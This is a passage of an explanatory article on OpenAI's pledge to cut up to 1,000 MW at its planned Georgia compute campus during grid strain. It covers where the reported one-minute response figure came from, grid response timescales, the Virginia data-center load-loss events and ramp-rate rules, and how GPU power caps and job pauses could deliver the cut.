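# How OpenAI's compute campuses are meant to cut their power demand within about a minute

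## What has OpenAI promised, and where does the one-minute figure come from?

On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced the Grid Protectors Program, a pledge that its future computing campuses in the United States will use less electricity when the power grid is under strain. The first campus covered is planned for Effingham County, Georgia, near Savannah. At full size it would need about 3,200 megawatts (MW), and OpenAI has agreed to cut up to 1,000 MW of that when the local utility, Georgia Power, needs relief. Some news coverage added that the cut would happen within about a minute. The campus does not exist yet, so the evidence consists of announcements, a contract that the public can read only in redacted form, and tests at other sites.

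### Why a few hours a year matter so much

A grid stores almost no electricity, so power stations (and lately batteries) have to supply whatever customers draw at the moment they draw it. The big generators on a grid spin in step, at speeds that keep the current in North America alternating at sixty cycles a second. When customers draw more than the stations supply, the difference comes from the generators' momentum, so they slow down and the frequency falls below sixty. Operators then call up more generation. If they run out, protective switches disconnect whole districts to keep the rest of the system running. Grid operators usually use "load shedding" to mean this forced disconnection.

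Demand is also very uneven. It climbs on hot afternoons, when air conditioners run everywhere at once, and on freezing mornings in places that heat with electricity. A utility needs enough power stations and wires for the worst of those hours, even if they sit half used for the rest of the year. CSIS, in *Power Access for AI*, notes that utilities still plan for worst-case demand both when they forecast and when they study whether a new customer can connect. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

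Customers of a hypothetical utility never need more than 15,000 MW, except for fifty hours a year when demand climbs to 16,000 MW. The utility has to pay for another 1,000 MW of power stations to cover those fifty hours, and they stand idle for the other 8,710. If one big customer could cut its demand by 1,000 MW whenever the peak came, the utility wouldn't need the extra stations. The customer would give up at most 50,000 megawatt-hours a year (a megawatt-hour is one megawatt for one hour), which is under 0.6% of what a steady 1,000 MW load uses in that time.

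That bargain is called demand response. A customer agrees to use less electricity when the utility or grid operator asks, and usually gets a payment, a lower rate or an earlier connection in return. The temporary cut is called a curtailment. Unlike a household in a blackout, the customer has agreed to the cut beforehand and can choose which machines to slow down.

Factories have made such deals for decades. Data center operators started later, mostly because they want power quickly. High-voltage lines typically take seven to ten years to build and a gas-fired power station four to five, even in Texas, according to Canary Media, a news site that covers clean energy. Operators can make a data center flexible much faster than that. In the summer of 2025, E&E News reported in *How data centers can learn to turn off and help the grid* that Google had signed agreements with two utilities to use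 less power when demand was high, and that the grid operator for the central US wanted to connect data centers sooner if they accepted limits on request.

### The pledge of November 2

In *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program*, OpenAI promises to work with utilities, regulators and policymakers on "arrangements" under which its future campuses would reduce demand. For every campus except the one in Georgia, OpenAI has therefore promised only to negotiate such arrangements.

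The pledge is also narrower than its name suggests. Geman (2026) reports for Axios, in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*, that it applies to US campuses that OpenAI develops directly. The company's first campus, in Abilene, Texas, is already running, so it is not a future campus. On this wording, computing that OpenAI rents in other companies' buildings would not count either.

OpenAI has described only loosely when its campuses would cut power. Its examples are a northern cold snap and a southern heat wave, and Geman mentions extreme weather or other emergencies. The company says it still has to agree with each utility on the size of the cut, "how quickly" it happens and how long it lasts. These terms will differ from campus to campus, and OpenAI plans to announce them as it settles them.

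That list doesn't say how often a campus would have to cut its demand, which makes a large difference to the cost. Utilities that sign flexibility deals with data centers normally set a maximum size for the cut, a minimum notice period, a duration and a limit on frequency, according to Construction Dive, a trade publication. The data center sets a minimum level of power that it will keep drawing to protect its critical work and equipment. Giving up 1,000 MW for twenty hours a year is a small sacrifice, but doing so for five hundred hours would mean forgoing 25 times as much electricity.

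A campus can also draw less power from the grid without computing less. If it switches to its own batteries, the utility sees much the same drop in demand as if the campus had slowed its chips. According to Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza un programa para que sus centros de datos ayuden* (2026), a Spanish wire report on the announcement, OpenAI intends to design buildings that can use less power and to work with grid operators on supplying power from on-site generators or storage. The report also mentions batteries and power controls to smooth out swings in demand.

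OpenAI has political and regulatory reasons to make these promises. Geman writes that the pledge comes amid a public and political backlash against data centers, just as OpenAI is starting to build its own. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity markets, has told grid operators to justify or reform how they connect very large customers, and some of the changes it seeks favor flexible ones. A permitting bill in the Senate would explicitly let states require data centers to limit their power use at times as a condition of service. If it passes, some of what OpenAI now volunteers could become a requirement for connecting to the grid.

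### What OpenAI had said before

OpenAI had discussed flexible load before its November pledge, in a 2025 filing to FERC and again in its January 2026 Stargate Community plan, a set of promises to the places that host its Stargate data centers. According to Schock (2026), in *OpenAI*, the plan included running sites as flexible loads that draw less power at times of peak strain. This is an important claim, but the source is weak, a German news item written with AI assistance. Bisnow, a commercial property news service, directly quotes a related part of the plan, in which OpenAI promised to pay its own way on energy and to tailor the commitment to each region's needs and grid conditions. The November pledge keeps the regional tailoring and adds a name, a national scope and a worked example with figures in megawatts.

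John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, told Geman that attitudes had changed across the industry. He said that in a meeting about a year earlier, people from another of the largest data center companies had defended the "five nines," the rule that a data center must be available 99.999% of the time. "I don't think anybody's doing that now," he said.

Five nines allows a little over five minutes of downtime a year. If lost capacity counts as downtime, losing a third of a campus's computing for four hours is equivalent to losing all of it for eighty minutes. A company that still held its whole campus to the old standard therefore could not sign a deal like the Georgia one without backup power to cover the gap. It is unclear whether the rest of the industry has abandoned that standard, because McCarrick was describing one meeting and an impression, and works for the company making the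 pledge.

### The Georgia agreement

OpenAI and Georgia Power announced the Effingham County project on July 22, 2026, more than three months before the national program. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) describes a contract for 3.2 gigawatts (3,200 MW), which the utility will deliver in phases between 2028 and 2032. The other public terms, given by Georgia Power (2026), are a 25-year agreement and up to 1,000 MW of what the utility calls flexible demand response. Georgia Power ranks this among the largest such commitments by a single facility in the country.

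The contract then went to the Georgia Public Service Commission, which regulates the utility. Under a rule from April 2025, Georgia Power must show the commission any new contract with a data center over 100 MW at least 30 days before signing it, and the commission's staff can object (The Current GA, 2026). The joint statement later signed by the staff and the utility treats July 27 as the filing date (Georgia Public Service Commission, 2026). They filed this statement of approval on the afternoon of August 26, about an hour before the 30-day deadline, according to *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (Kann and Swartz, 2026). It was the seventh contract to pass under these rules. The commissioners never voted on it, which the Sierra Club criticizes in *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract* (2026). Consumer groups also doubt that the deal fully protects other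 customers from costs.

OpenAI and Georgia Power describe the cut somewhat differently. OpenAI says the campus will "proactively reduce its power consumption before residential customers are impacted," which sounds like a customer controlling its own systems, perhaps acting early. Georgia Power says it will be able to "reduce energy delivered to the OpenAI facility during certain times," which sounds more like the utility controlling the supply. Both could be loose descriptions of one procedure, in which the utility sends a signal and the campus reduces its load. The public terms don't settle who does what, though the effects inside the building would be very different if an operator slowed the chips in an orderly way than if the utility opened a breaker.

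The trigger for these cuts is also vague. Georgia Power refers to "times of high demand," and *Tech giant OpenAI plans to build $20 billion data center* (Van Brimmer, 2026) refers to peak hours. Peak hours occur every year, but the emergencies in the November announcement are rarer, so a 25-year agreement based on them would burden OpenAI much less.

A cut of 1,000 MW out of 3,200 MW is 31% of full load. The actual share may differ, because "up to" makes 1,000 MW a ceiling and the campus will not always be at full load, and cannot be in its early years. Neither company's July announcement gives the size of each phase or specifies whether the flexible part grows with the rest. If only 1,000 MW were connected at first, a 1,000 MW cut would mean turning everything off.

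Even when the campus is complete, its power draw will vary. The phrase "up to 1,000 MW" fits two kinds of contract. Suppose the campus is using 2,800 MW on a hot afternoon when it is told to cut demand. If the contract requires a drop of 1,000 MW from current use, the campus falls to 1,800 MW, a 36% cut. If the contract instead sets a fixed level the campus must come down to, which engineers call a firm service level, the cut could be smaller. With a level of 2,200 MW, for example, the campus has to drop only 600 MW, or 21%.

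Georgia Power expects to invest in fewer new power stations because of the campus's flexibility. It would then rely on the cut in demand as it would have relied on the stations it didn't build, so the campus has to deliver that cut even in the worst hour of the worst summer, for as long as the agreement runs. Even if the campus usually managed the cut, a failure on the hottest day would leave Georgia Power short of electricity with nothing else to turn to.

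If the campus is at full load when the cut begins, it would still draw 2,200 MW during the cut, and somebody has to build the supply for that. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026), a summary of the announcement, reports that OpenAI acknowledges flexibility cannot replace investment in new supply and transmission.

### Is it really 700,000 households?

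OpenAI says 1,000 MW is the average draw of some 700,000 households, more than Boston and Washington, D.C., combined. The arithmetic is sound, since it implies 1.43 kilowatts per household, or about 1,040 kilowatt-hours a month. Kann and Swartz report that Georgia Power uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month for an average home when it models bills, which would make 1,000 MW enough for 730,000 homes. Van Brimmer's figure for the whole campus, 3,200 MW for 2.25 million homes, implies almost exactly the same use per home as OpenAI's.

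OpenAI's comparison uses the average home's power demand, but people tend to drop the word "average" when they repeat it. Geman, for example, gives the figure as the power use of roughly 700,000 homes. A yearly average includes mild April nights when homes use little power. Georgia Power would call for the cut in a heat wave, when a house running its air conditioning may draw two or three times the average. At 3.5 kilowatts per home, an assumption for illustration, 1,000 MW would cover about 290,000 homes. That still fits OpenAI's other claim, quoted by Europa Press, that the cut could keep air conditioning on in hundreds of thousands of homes during extreme heat.

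The 1,000 MW that the campus frees is power it would otherwise have used itself. During that hour, the grid still carries 2,200 MW more demand than it would without the campus, which by OpenAI's own conversion is the average use of about 1.5 million households. The household comparison gives a fair idea of the size of the cut, but it is a poor guide to whether the neighbors end up with more power to spare, since that depends on what Georgia Power builds.

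### The minute

On November 3, the day after the announcement, the Russian technology site 3DNews put the one-minute figure in its headline. Tom's Hardware published *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand* the same day, and the two articles have such similar openings that 3DNews may have worked from the American one. However, the one-minute figure does not appear in the opening of the Tom's Hardware article. Jowi Morales writes in the article that data centers would draw less power as local demand rises, and that this could let them start up sooner instead of waiting for new power sources.

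The reports closest to OpenAI do not include the one-minute figure either. Geman's Axios story omits it, though he evidently had the text before its release, since the story refers to what OpenAI "will state" later that day. Newsroom America and Europa Press both summarize the announcement in detail, including the number of households, but neither gives a response time. In July, Georgia Power and OpenAI both gave the megawatts and the years but not the response speed.

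OpenAI has said that it still has to agree with utilities on "how quickly" its campuses will cut their power demand. This suggests that it has not set itself a national standard of one minute, since it would then have had little reason to leave the speed open and good reason to advertise the number.

Georgia is a partial exception, because there the contract already exists. A demand response contract would normally specify timing as well as megawatts, so the redacted text probably includes a response time, though it could as easily be ten minutes or an hour as one minute. OpenAI's engineers may also have a design goal that somebody mentioned to a reporter. But the earliest traceable source for the one-minute figure is the 3DNews headline, so for now it is best to treat it as a reporter's wording rather than a known contract term or a goal OpenAI is known to have set.

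The one-minute figure is ambiguous because it could refer to a notice period or a response time. A notice period is the time between the utility's call and the moment when the cut must begin or be complete. Response time runs from the utility's signal until the meter shows the full agreed cut. Suppose Georgia Power sees a heat wave in the forecast and tells OpenAI on Tuesday to cut 1,000 MW by four o'clock on Wednesday. The campus then has a day to finish jobs, move others and charge its batteries, so it hardly matters whether the final step down takes one minute or twenty. If a large power station instead fails without warning at four o'clock and the signal arrives seconds later, a one-minute response means that the campus must make the whole cut within a minute, whatever the chips are doing.

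Everything Georgia Power has said publicly about the deal's purpose concerns periods of high demand, such as heat waves, and the power stations it hopes to avoid building. Utilities can usually predict these peaks hours ahead, so a one-minute response would be worth paying for only if the utility also wanted the campus to help with sudden failures.

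## How fast does the grid need demand to fall, and can it fall too fast?

Grid operators need some cuts in demand within seconds and others only by the next afternoon. A one-minute response is far faster than a forecast heat wave requires, but too slow for the first seconds after a large power station fails.

A cut can also be too fast. When a very large customer drops off the grid without warning, voltage and frequency rise, and other equipment may disconnect in response. Data centers in northern Virginia have caused three such events since 2024.

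### From half a second to a day ahead

Suppose a reactor at Plant Vogtle, a nuclear station in eastern Georgia, shuts down unexpectedly. The grid immediately loses about 1,100 MW, and its frequency drops below 60 hertz (Hz, or cycles a second). Within a few seconds, automatic controls at other power stations detect the drop and raise output. If that isn't enough, relays start disconnecting customers. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) reports that Ameren, a Midwestern utility, disconnects them in blocks of roughly 10% at about 59.3, 59.0 and 58.7 Hz.

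At this stage, a customer can help only with equipment that reacts directly to the frequency, because there is no time for a phone call. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has long paid large industrial customers to install relays that disconnect them within about half a second when the frequency falls to 59.7 Hz. A campus that needed a minute to cut its demand would act too late, because by then the frequency would normally have stopped falling or the forced disconnections would already have begun.

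The generators that stepped in have used up some of their spare capacity, which leaves the grid exposed if another station fails. Operators therefore try to bring in replacement power within about ten minutes. Customers can provide some of this reserve by cutting their demand. In PJM, the grid that stretches from New Jersey to Illinois and includes most of Virginia, customers who sell this reserve have traditionally had ten minutes to make the cut and have had to hold it for up to half an hour. A one-minute response would easily meet that deadline, and a 1,000 MW cut would offset nearly all of the lost reactor's output.

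Emergency demand response is slower. It covers shortages that build up over hours, for example when several power stations are out of service on a hot day. PJM has traditionally given participating customers 30 minutes' notice, or one or two hours if they could show they needed it. Many are factories, where workers may have to stop a production line safely.

When a grid operator forecasts a peak in demand, it can warn customers the day before. New York's operator has traditionally alerted the customers who cut power in emergencies a day ahead, confirmed the call at least two hours before the start, and expected them to hold the cut for four hours. Georgia Power's stated purpose is relief at times of high demand, and a campus that took an hour to reduce its load would serve that purpose almost as well as one that took a minute.

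### What a fast response adds

At a forecast peak, speed helps mainly by letting the operator wait longer before deciding whether to call for a cut. With a two-hour notice period, the operator has to decide at two o'clock whether there will be a shortage at four. Clouds may arrive in the meantime, or a power station may return from repair. Waiting too long risks a blackout, so the safe choice is to call for the cut whenever a shortage looks possible.

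Suppose forecasts point to a possible shortage on twenty afternoons in a summer, but a shortage occurs on only six. If Georgia Power had to give two hours' notice, it might ask the campus to cut demand on all twenty. If the campus could respond in a minute, the utility could watch actual demand and ask for cuts on only the six. At four hours per event, the campus would avoid 56 hours of reduced computing.

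Waiting is riskier, however, because the operator has less time to recover if the campus fails to respond. With two hours' notice, the operator still has some time to buy power elsewhere or start another generator. With one minute's notice at the worst moment of the day, forced disconnection may be the only option left. A utility would therefore want strong evidence that the fast cut works before relying on it.

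The campus's operator might also prefer more warning, which would give it time to finish or move jobs. A contract can satisfy both sides by combining a day-ahead warning of a possible cut with a final signal that takes effect within a minute. It isn't clear from the public terms whether the Georgia agreement does this.

The same speed would let the campus help after a sudden failure, as in the Vogtle example. That service would come with much less warning than peak relief and probably involve shorter cuts. OpenAI is leaving response speeds to be agreed campus by campus, so future sites could provide either service or both.

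### How 1,500 MW vanished in Virginia

Around 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. The failure caused a short circuit, which engineers call a fault. In January 2025, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the US grid, published its review of what followed.

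Protective switches isolated the line within a few hundredths of a second, as they should. They then tried to reconnect it automatically, because many faults disappear on their own. This one was permanent, so each attempt caused another fault. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* counts six faults in 82 seconds. Each one lowered the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal for no more than 66 milliseconds.

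Data centers have batteries that take over when the voltage dips. In many designs, the load returns to the grid almost immediately once the voltage recovers. But some of the data centers also had a control scheme that typically moved the building to backup power if it counted three dips within a minute, and kept it there until somebody reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW then left the grid and stayed off for hours. The utility's equipment disconnected none of the total loss of about 1,500 MW.

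Each setting made sense for its own building, since repeated dips give an operator good reason to expect an outage. The trouble came when many buildings in the same area reacted to the same dips in the same way.

When that much demand disappears, power stations produce more than customers are using. The surplus speeds up the generators, so the frequency rises. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. Utilities often use capacitor banks to support the voltage near large loads, and these keep pushing it up after the load has gone. In July 2024 the voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off capacitor banks to bring it down. The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. NERC concluded that neither the voltage nor the frequency had risen to a dangerous level.

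A larger loss of demand could cause power stations to disconnect as well. In the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that includes Virginia and Georgia, generators' protective settings must let them run continuously below 60.5 Hz, according to NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026). Above that, some may shut down after a time, and if enough do, the surplus of power becomes a shortage. In the 2024 event, the frequency rose less than a tenth of the way from the normal 60 Hz to that limit.

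If frequency rises roughly in proportion to the demand lost, a sudden drop of 1,000 MW under similar conditions would add about 0.03 Hz. This suggests that the Georgia cut alone would not threaten the frequency of such a large grid. Local voltage would be a more serious concern because the whole reduction would happen at one site.

### The larger repeat in 2026

At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service. Data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which caused data centers drawing a further 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM puts the overall loss at about 3,800 MW, the largest such event in its history and nearly 4% of the demand on its system at the time.

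The figures don't quite match. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM's total demand fell by 3,779 MW. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026), written for the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, gives roughly 3,000 MW, close to the size of the first wave alone. Each figure is at least about twice the 2024 loss.

PJM's operators turned down generation and brought the imbalance back within its permitted limit in nine minutes; the standard allows thirty. PJM reports no significant effect on reliability. The second wave is still worrying, because those data centers were reacting to the sudden loss of other data centers' demand as well as to the original fault. With more data centers in the same area, the chain of disconnections could continue for longer.

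A planned cut is easier to manage because operators know its size and location beforehand and can prepare to adjust generators and capacitor banks. With only a minute's warning, though, much of that adjustment would have to be automatic.

### What regulators have done about it

NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024, a month after the first Virginia event, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026). NERC could not order data centers to change their settings, because its standards bind only registered companies, mostly utilities, generators and grid operators. In its early measures, NERC therefore asked those companies to manage the risk.

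In September 2025, NERC sent them an alert with recommended practices. According to NERC (2026), the replies showed that computing loads could grow exponentially over the next four years and posed significant risks. In January 2026, NERC (2026) announced a second incident review, of cryptocurrency mines outside Virginia that had reduced their demand during faults.

NERC followed with a stronger alert on May 4, 2026. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven "essential actions." Among other things, grid planners should find out how fast each computing load can ramp up and down, in megawatts per minute, and grid operators should establish direct communication with each load. The companies had to report their progress by August 3, but they face no penalty for not taking the actions.

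The guideline that NERC published the same month is also voluntary. It recommends testing a site's demand response signals, and the cut itself, before the site enters service. It also advises operators to keep enough flexible generation ready for the largest drop in demand they can expect. Operators already plan for the sudden loss of their largest power station, and under this advice they would also plan for the sudden loss of large customers.

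On July 16, six days before the 3,800 MW loss in Virginia, federal regulators at FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for computing loads by the end of 2026. PJM does not expect minimum requirements for ride-through, the ability to stay connected through disturbances, until 2027.

Texas moved sooner, with a ride-through rule that its utility commission approved on July 9 and that took effect on August 1. Under the rule, set out in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), a new large computing load has to stay connected for at least 0.15 seconds when the voltage falls below 35% of normal, and for longer in shallower dips. Once the voltage recovers, the load generally has two seconds to return to at least 90% of its earlier power draw.

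The rule would have covered every dip in the 2024 Virginia event, since the longest lasted less than half of that 0.15 seconds. It also forbids a site to disconnect from the grid just because it has counted several dips that it should be able to withstand. If the equipment needs a limit on the number of dips, the site must tolerate at least six in 90 seconds, which is close to the six in 82 seconds that occurred in Virginia.

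Opponents argued that some of the required technology might not be available and that ERCOT had no authority to impose such rules on its customers. Projects far enough along by November 14, 2025, are exempt, so many existing data centers can keep their old settings. But the rule may spread. According to Henry, a draft NERC paper recommends it as a baseline for national requirements.

The most important exception for demand response covers loads providing a paid grid service that calls for them to disconnect or reduce their use. ERCOT does not require these loads to ride through a frequency disturbance, so a sudden drop is acceptable when the grid operator has arranged it and is counting on it.

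### A thousand megawatts in sixty seconds

If the Georgia campus cut 1,000 MW at a steady rate over one minute, its draw would fall by about 17 MW every second. That is much slower than in the Virginia events, when a similar or larger load dropped off the grid almost at once. But it is far faster than the ramp limits that utilities have begun to write for large customers would allow.

Southern Company, Georgia Power's parent, limits large loads to 20 MW per minute under normal operation, according to Zahedi and colleagues. They compared the rules of seven utilities and grid operators in 2025 and found no other with a numerical cap. California ISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements* (2026) has since proposed the same limit for most of California, averaged over any ten minutes. *Large Load Performance Requirements*, from ESIG, a nonprofit group of grid engineers, lists ramp limits among the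 requirements that operators are increasingly developing.

At 20 MW per minute, a 1,000 MW cut takes 50 minutes, so a one-minute cut is fifty times as fast. Because California averages the rate over ten minutes, a site can change its draw by 200 MW quickly if it then stays level for the rest of that period. A 1,000 MW cut would still be five times that limit.

These limits exist mainly to control everyday swings in demand. AI training can change a site's power draw very quickly, and operators have to keep generators ready to compensate. The California proposal also aims to keep the frequency within 0.036 Hz of normal, because larger deviations can trigger automatic responses from power stations across the western grid, and frequent responses wear out the stations' machinery.

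It is less clear how the limits apply when the utility asks for a cut. Southern's cap covers "normal operation," and a grid emergency is arguably not normal. California's proposal covers routine changes and restarts but exempts automatic responses to faults, and a planned demand response event isn't clearly either. If Southern's cap did apply to the Georgia campus during a called cut, a one-minute response would be impossible at full size, so a contract requiring one would need an explicit exception.

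Whether such an exception would be wise depends on the state of the grid. Losing a reactor leaves a shortage of about 1,100 MW, so removing 1,000 MW of demand helps restore the balance. Just before a forecast peak, however, supply and demand may still match, and removing 1,000 MW in a minute would then create a surplus unless other power stations reduced their output equally fast. A large gas-fired plant can typically change its output by tens of megawatts a minute, so dozens would have to turn down together.

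To relieve peak demand, Georgia Power would probably want the campus to reduce its power use over half an hour or more, even if it could do so in a minute. The fast cut would be most useful after a failure on the grid.

A response time also says nothing about how the load falls along the way. A campus could wait 55 seconds and then drop 1,000 MW in the last five, at 200 MW per second, and still meet a one-minute deadline. The contract would need to limit the ramp rate as well as the total time. (How chips and scheduling software can produce a steady ramp is a matter for the next section.)

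The campus should also avoid repeatedly overshooting and correcting its demand. In large grids, groups of generators naturally swing against one another, and NERC warns that loads cycling between about 0.1 and 2 times a second can reinforce these swings. A control system that added and removed load every few seconds while trying to reach the right level could fall into that range.

### Why the return needs a limit too

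When the event ends, demand could return too fast. If 1,000 MW came back in a few seconds, the grid would face much the same problem as if a large power station had failed, and its reserves might be smaller than before the event. After an unexpected loss of demand, an operator may have to shut down some generators to get rid of the surplus. NERC warns that if the load then returns quickly, there may not be enough generation running to meet it. A peak event poses a similar risk, since the operator may take generators offline as evening demand falls.

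Automatic equipment can bring demand back very abruptly. One line of battery backup units waits for one second of stable voltage and then moves its load back to the grid over ten seconds by default, according to slides from a conference held by NERC (2026). If units like these were carrying 1,000 MW of a campus's load and all moved it back at once, demand would rise by 100 MW per second, which is 300 times the 20 MW per minute that Southern allows.

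That quick return is useful after a fault lasting a fraction of a second, because the power stations are still producing as much as before and the grid needs the load back immediately. California's proposal would therefore require data centers to return to 90% of their earlier draw within three seconds of the voltage recovering. But it applies the 20 MW per minute limit when they restart after an outage, because by then operators may have reduced generation to match the lower demand. The Georgia campus would need controls that can distinguish a brief fault from an outage.

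At 20 MW per minute, the campus would take 50 minutes to recover the full 1,000 MW. During that time it would be short 500 MW on average, or about 417 megawatt-hours in total. After a four-hour cut, the slow return would increase the electricity the campus had gone without by roughly 10%.

The limit might have to be stricter when several campuses respond to the same event. Ten campuses each returning at 20 MW per minute would together add 200 MW every minute, so the operator might have to stagger their restarts. Batteries that had covered part of the cut could add further demand, since they would need recharging just as the chips returned to full power. After the 2024 event, NERC recommended that operating agreements with large loads specify how fast they may reconnect, even though the return that night had caused no significant trouble.

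## How would a campus cut its computing power within a minute?

AI chips can lower their power draw in about a tenth of a second. Most of the minute would be spent passing the utility's request through several layers of software, saving work before jobs stop, and checking that the meter shows the cut. Cooling equipment responds more slowly, so the computers would have to make nearly all of the cut in the first minute.

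OpenAI has not published a control design for the Georgia campus. Other companies and researchers have described how they control power in existing clusters (groups of networked servers that can work on one job together), and a new campus would probably use similar methods. One of the most detailed accounts describes a 150 MW Meta site, about a twentieth of the size planned in Georgia.

### From the utility to the servers

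The cut begins with a message from the utility. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a London trial in which each message specified how much power to cut, when to start, how long to hold the cut and how fast to ramp down and up. (Most of the paper's authors work for Emerald AI, which sells software for this purpose.) Such a message should cross a dedicated network link in well under a second. A phone call from the utility to the campus could take up the whole minute, so the campus would need to respond automatically.

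The message goes to a site controller, the software that manages power for the whole campus. Unless the contract sets a firm service level, the controller needs a fresh reading of the campus's power use to work out its target. It then divides the cut among the buildings and clusters.

A minute is too short for trial and error, so the controller has to predict how much power each action will save. Emerald's software builds a library of how much power different jobs use. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier trial in Phoenix, the software's predictions had a typical error of about 4.5% of the cluster's average power. On a campus drawing 2,200 MW, the same percentage error would be about 100 MW, though errors on many separate jobs would partly cancel out. A cautious operator would cut somewhat more than the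 contract requires, then restore the extra power once the meter confirmed the surplus.

The instructions then go to each cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips and queues the jobs waiting to run. The London cluster used a common scheduler called SLURM, and the controller used SLURM's job priorities to choose which jobs to slow down first.

Finally, a small management program on each server carries out the command. In Phoenix, the controller put commands in a shared memory store, which the programs monitored for changes. This lets all the servers act in parallel, so a large cluster need not take much longer than a small one. That matters in Georgia, where the full campus could hold around 1.7 million AI chips if each drew 1 kilowatt and together they used just over half of the site's power.

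### Lowering the power cap

A power cap limits how much power a chip may draw. The AI chips in these clusters are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Their built-in controls measure the power draw and lower the clock speed and voltage until the draw is under the cap. The job keeps running, but more slowly.

Most of a busy chip's power goes into switching its transistors on and off. This switching power is roughly proportional to *V*² × *f*, where *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. A slower chip can also run at a lower voltage, so a small loss of speed saves a lot of power. If both voltage and frequency fall by 10%, switching power falls to 0.9³, or 73%, of its original level. Further slowing saves less once the voltage reaches the lowest level at which the chip works reliably, because only the frequency can still fall.

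Constantinescu and Atienza (2026), in *GridPilot*, timed each step of applying a power cap on a server with three NVIDIA V100s, a GPU launched in 2017. A test signal took about 1 millisecond to arrive. A small program on a reserved processor core then looked up the new cap in a table prepared in advance and sent it to every chip by the sixth millisecond. The chips had nearly reached their new power level after a median of 97 milliseconds across 90 trials.

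When the researchers sent the commands through ordinary Python software instead, the slowest 1% took more than 250 milliseconds. That delay could matter for services that respond to grid frequency in under a second, but it makes no practical difference to a one-minute cut. However, the timings come from power readings at the chips in a single server, so they don't include any delay from coordinating thousands of servers.

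Meta uses power caps on a much larger scale. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's software, Dimmer, which gradually lowers the caps on the chips behind a switchboard when the load nears 97% of the switchboard's limit. Dimmer measures power every second and averages the readings over seven seconds, so that brief spikes don't trigger it. Meta built it to protect its own equipment, but a utility's signal could trigger the same kind of control.

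The first part of the cut reduces performance only slightly. In simulations of large training runs at Meta, lowering the cap on a GB200, a recent NVIDIA chip, from 1,200 to 1,000 watts reduced its power by 17% and its performance by 5%. Lowering the cap to 900 watts reduced power by 25% and performance by 12%. Below that, the chip's memory also starts to slow down. Its bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, is the same at 1,000 watts as at 1,200 but 15% lower at 800. Colangelo and colleagues also found that performance fell faster at lower caps, and that training a model from scratch lost more performance than other jobs did in the middle of the range.

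In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step and exchange results after each round of calculation. If one chip has a lower power cap, the others finish each round early and wait for it. Meta's engineers therefore recommend spreading a cut evenly. To save 100 kilowatts on a job with 1,000 chips, they would take 100 watts from each chip rather than 500 watts from each of 200 chips. An uneven cap can also reduce total power by more than the controller calculated. If a job spans two buildings and the cap applies in only one, the chips in the other will spend more time waiting and draw less power.

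A power cap also saves nothing on a chip already drawing less than the cap. If a chip is drawing 700 watts because its job spends most of its time moving data, a 900-watt cap has no effect. The controller therefore has to estimate the saving from the chips' actual power draw, because using their rated maximum would make the estimate too high.

### Pausing a job

Pausing a job saves far more power per chip than capping does. When an NVIDIA H100 stops calculating to wait for data from other chips, its power draw falls by about 80% almost immediately, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply to smooth out such swings. That is more than three times the saving from a cap that cuts power by 25%, but the job makes no progress during the pause.

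A training run keeps its latest progress in the chips' memory. If the operator ends the job and releases the chips, that progress is lost unless the software first saves a checkpoint, a copy from which the run can resume. In Phoenix, the software sent training jobs a command to save a checkpoint immediately before it suspended them.

Whether a checkpoint can be saved within a minute depends on the model's size and the storage's speed. A model with a trillion parameters might need 14 bytes per parameter, including the extra data used in training, so its checkpoint would be 14 terabytes. Storage that writes 1 terabyte a second would save it in 14 seconds. At a tenth of that speed, saving would take 140 seconds and the pause would come too late. With a few minutes' notice, the campus could save the checkpoint before the cut was due. If there were no notice, the operator could stop the job without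 saving and lose the work done since the last regular checkpoint.

Operators may also be able to pause a training run between two steps and keep its progress in memory. A step usually takes seconds, so the pause could start quickly, and chips already draw much less power while they wait for data. But the software that connects the chips usually treats several minutes without communication as a failure and ends the job, so engineers would have to change that setting. If a server broke down during the pause, the run would still have to go back to its last checkpoint.

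When jobs stop, power can fall much too quickly. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) reports measurements from a 40 MW cluster. After a fault in a training job, power fell at up to 193.7 MW per second, fast enough to lose the full 40 MW in about a fifth of a second. A campus pausing many large jobs would need to stop them in small groups or gradually lower their power caps first.

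Some chips and software already slow such drops by burning power on purpose. NVIDIA offers a "power burner" mode for this, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026). Meta's version runs meaningless calculations whenever a training job leaves the chips briefly idle, and can draw nearly 800 watts per chip. This keeps the load steady during normal training, but if Meta paused a job between steps and left the smoothing software on, a chip might keep drawing 800 watts instead of falling to perhaps 240. The controller would have to turn the smoothing down gradually as part of the cut.

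### Giving a job fewer chips

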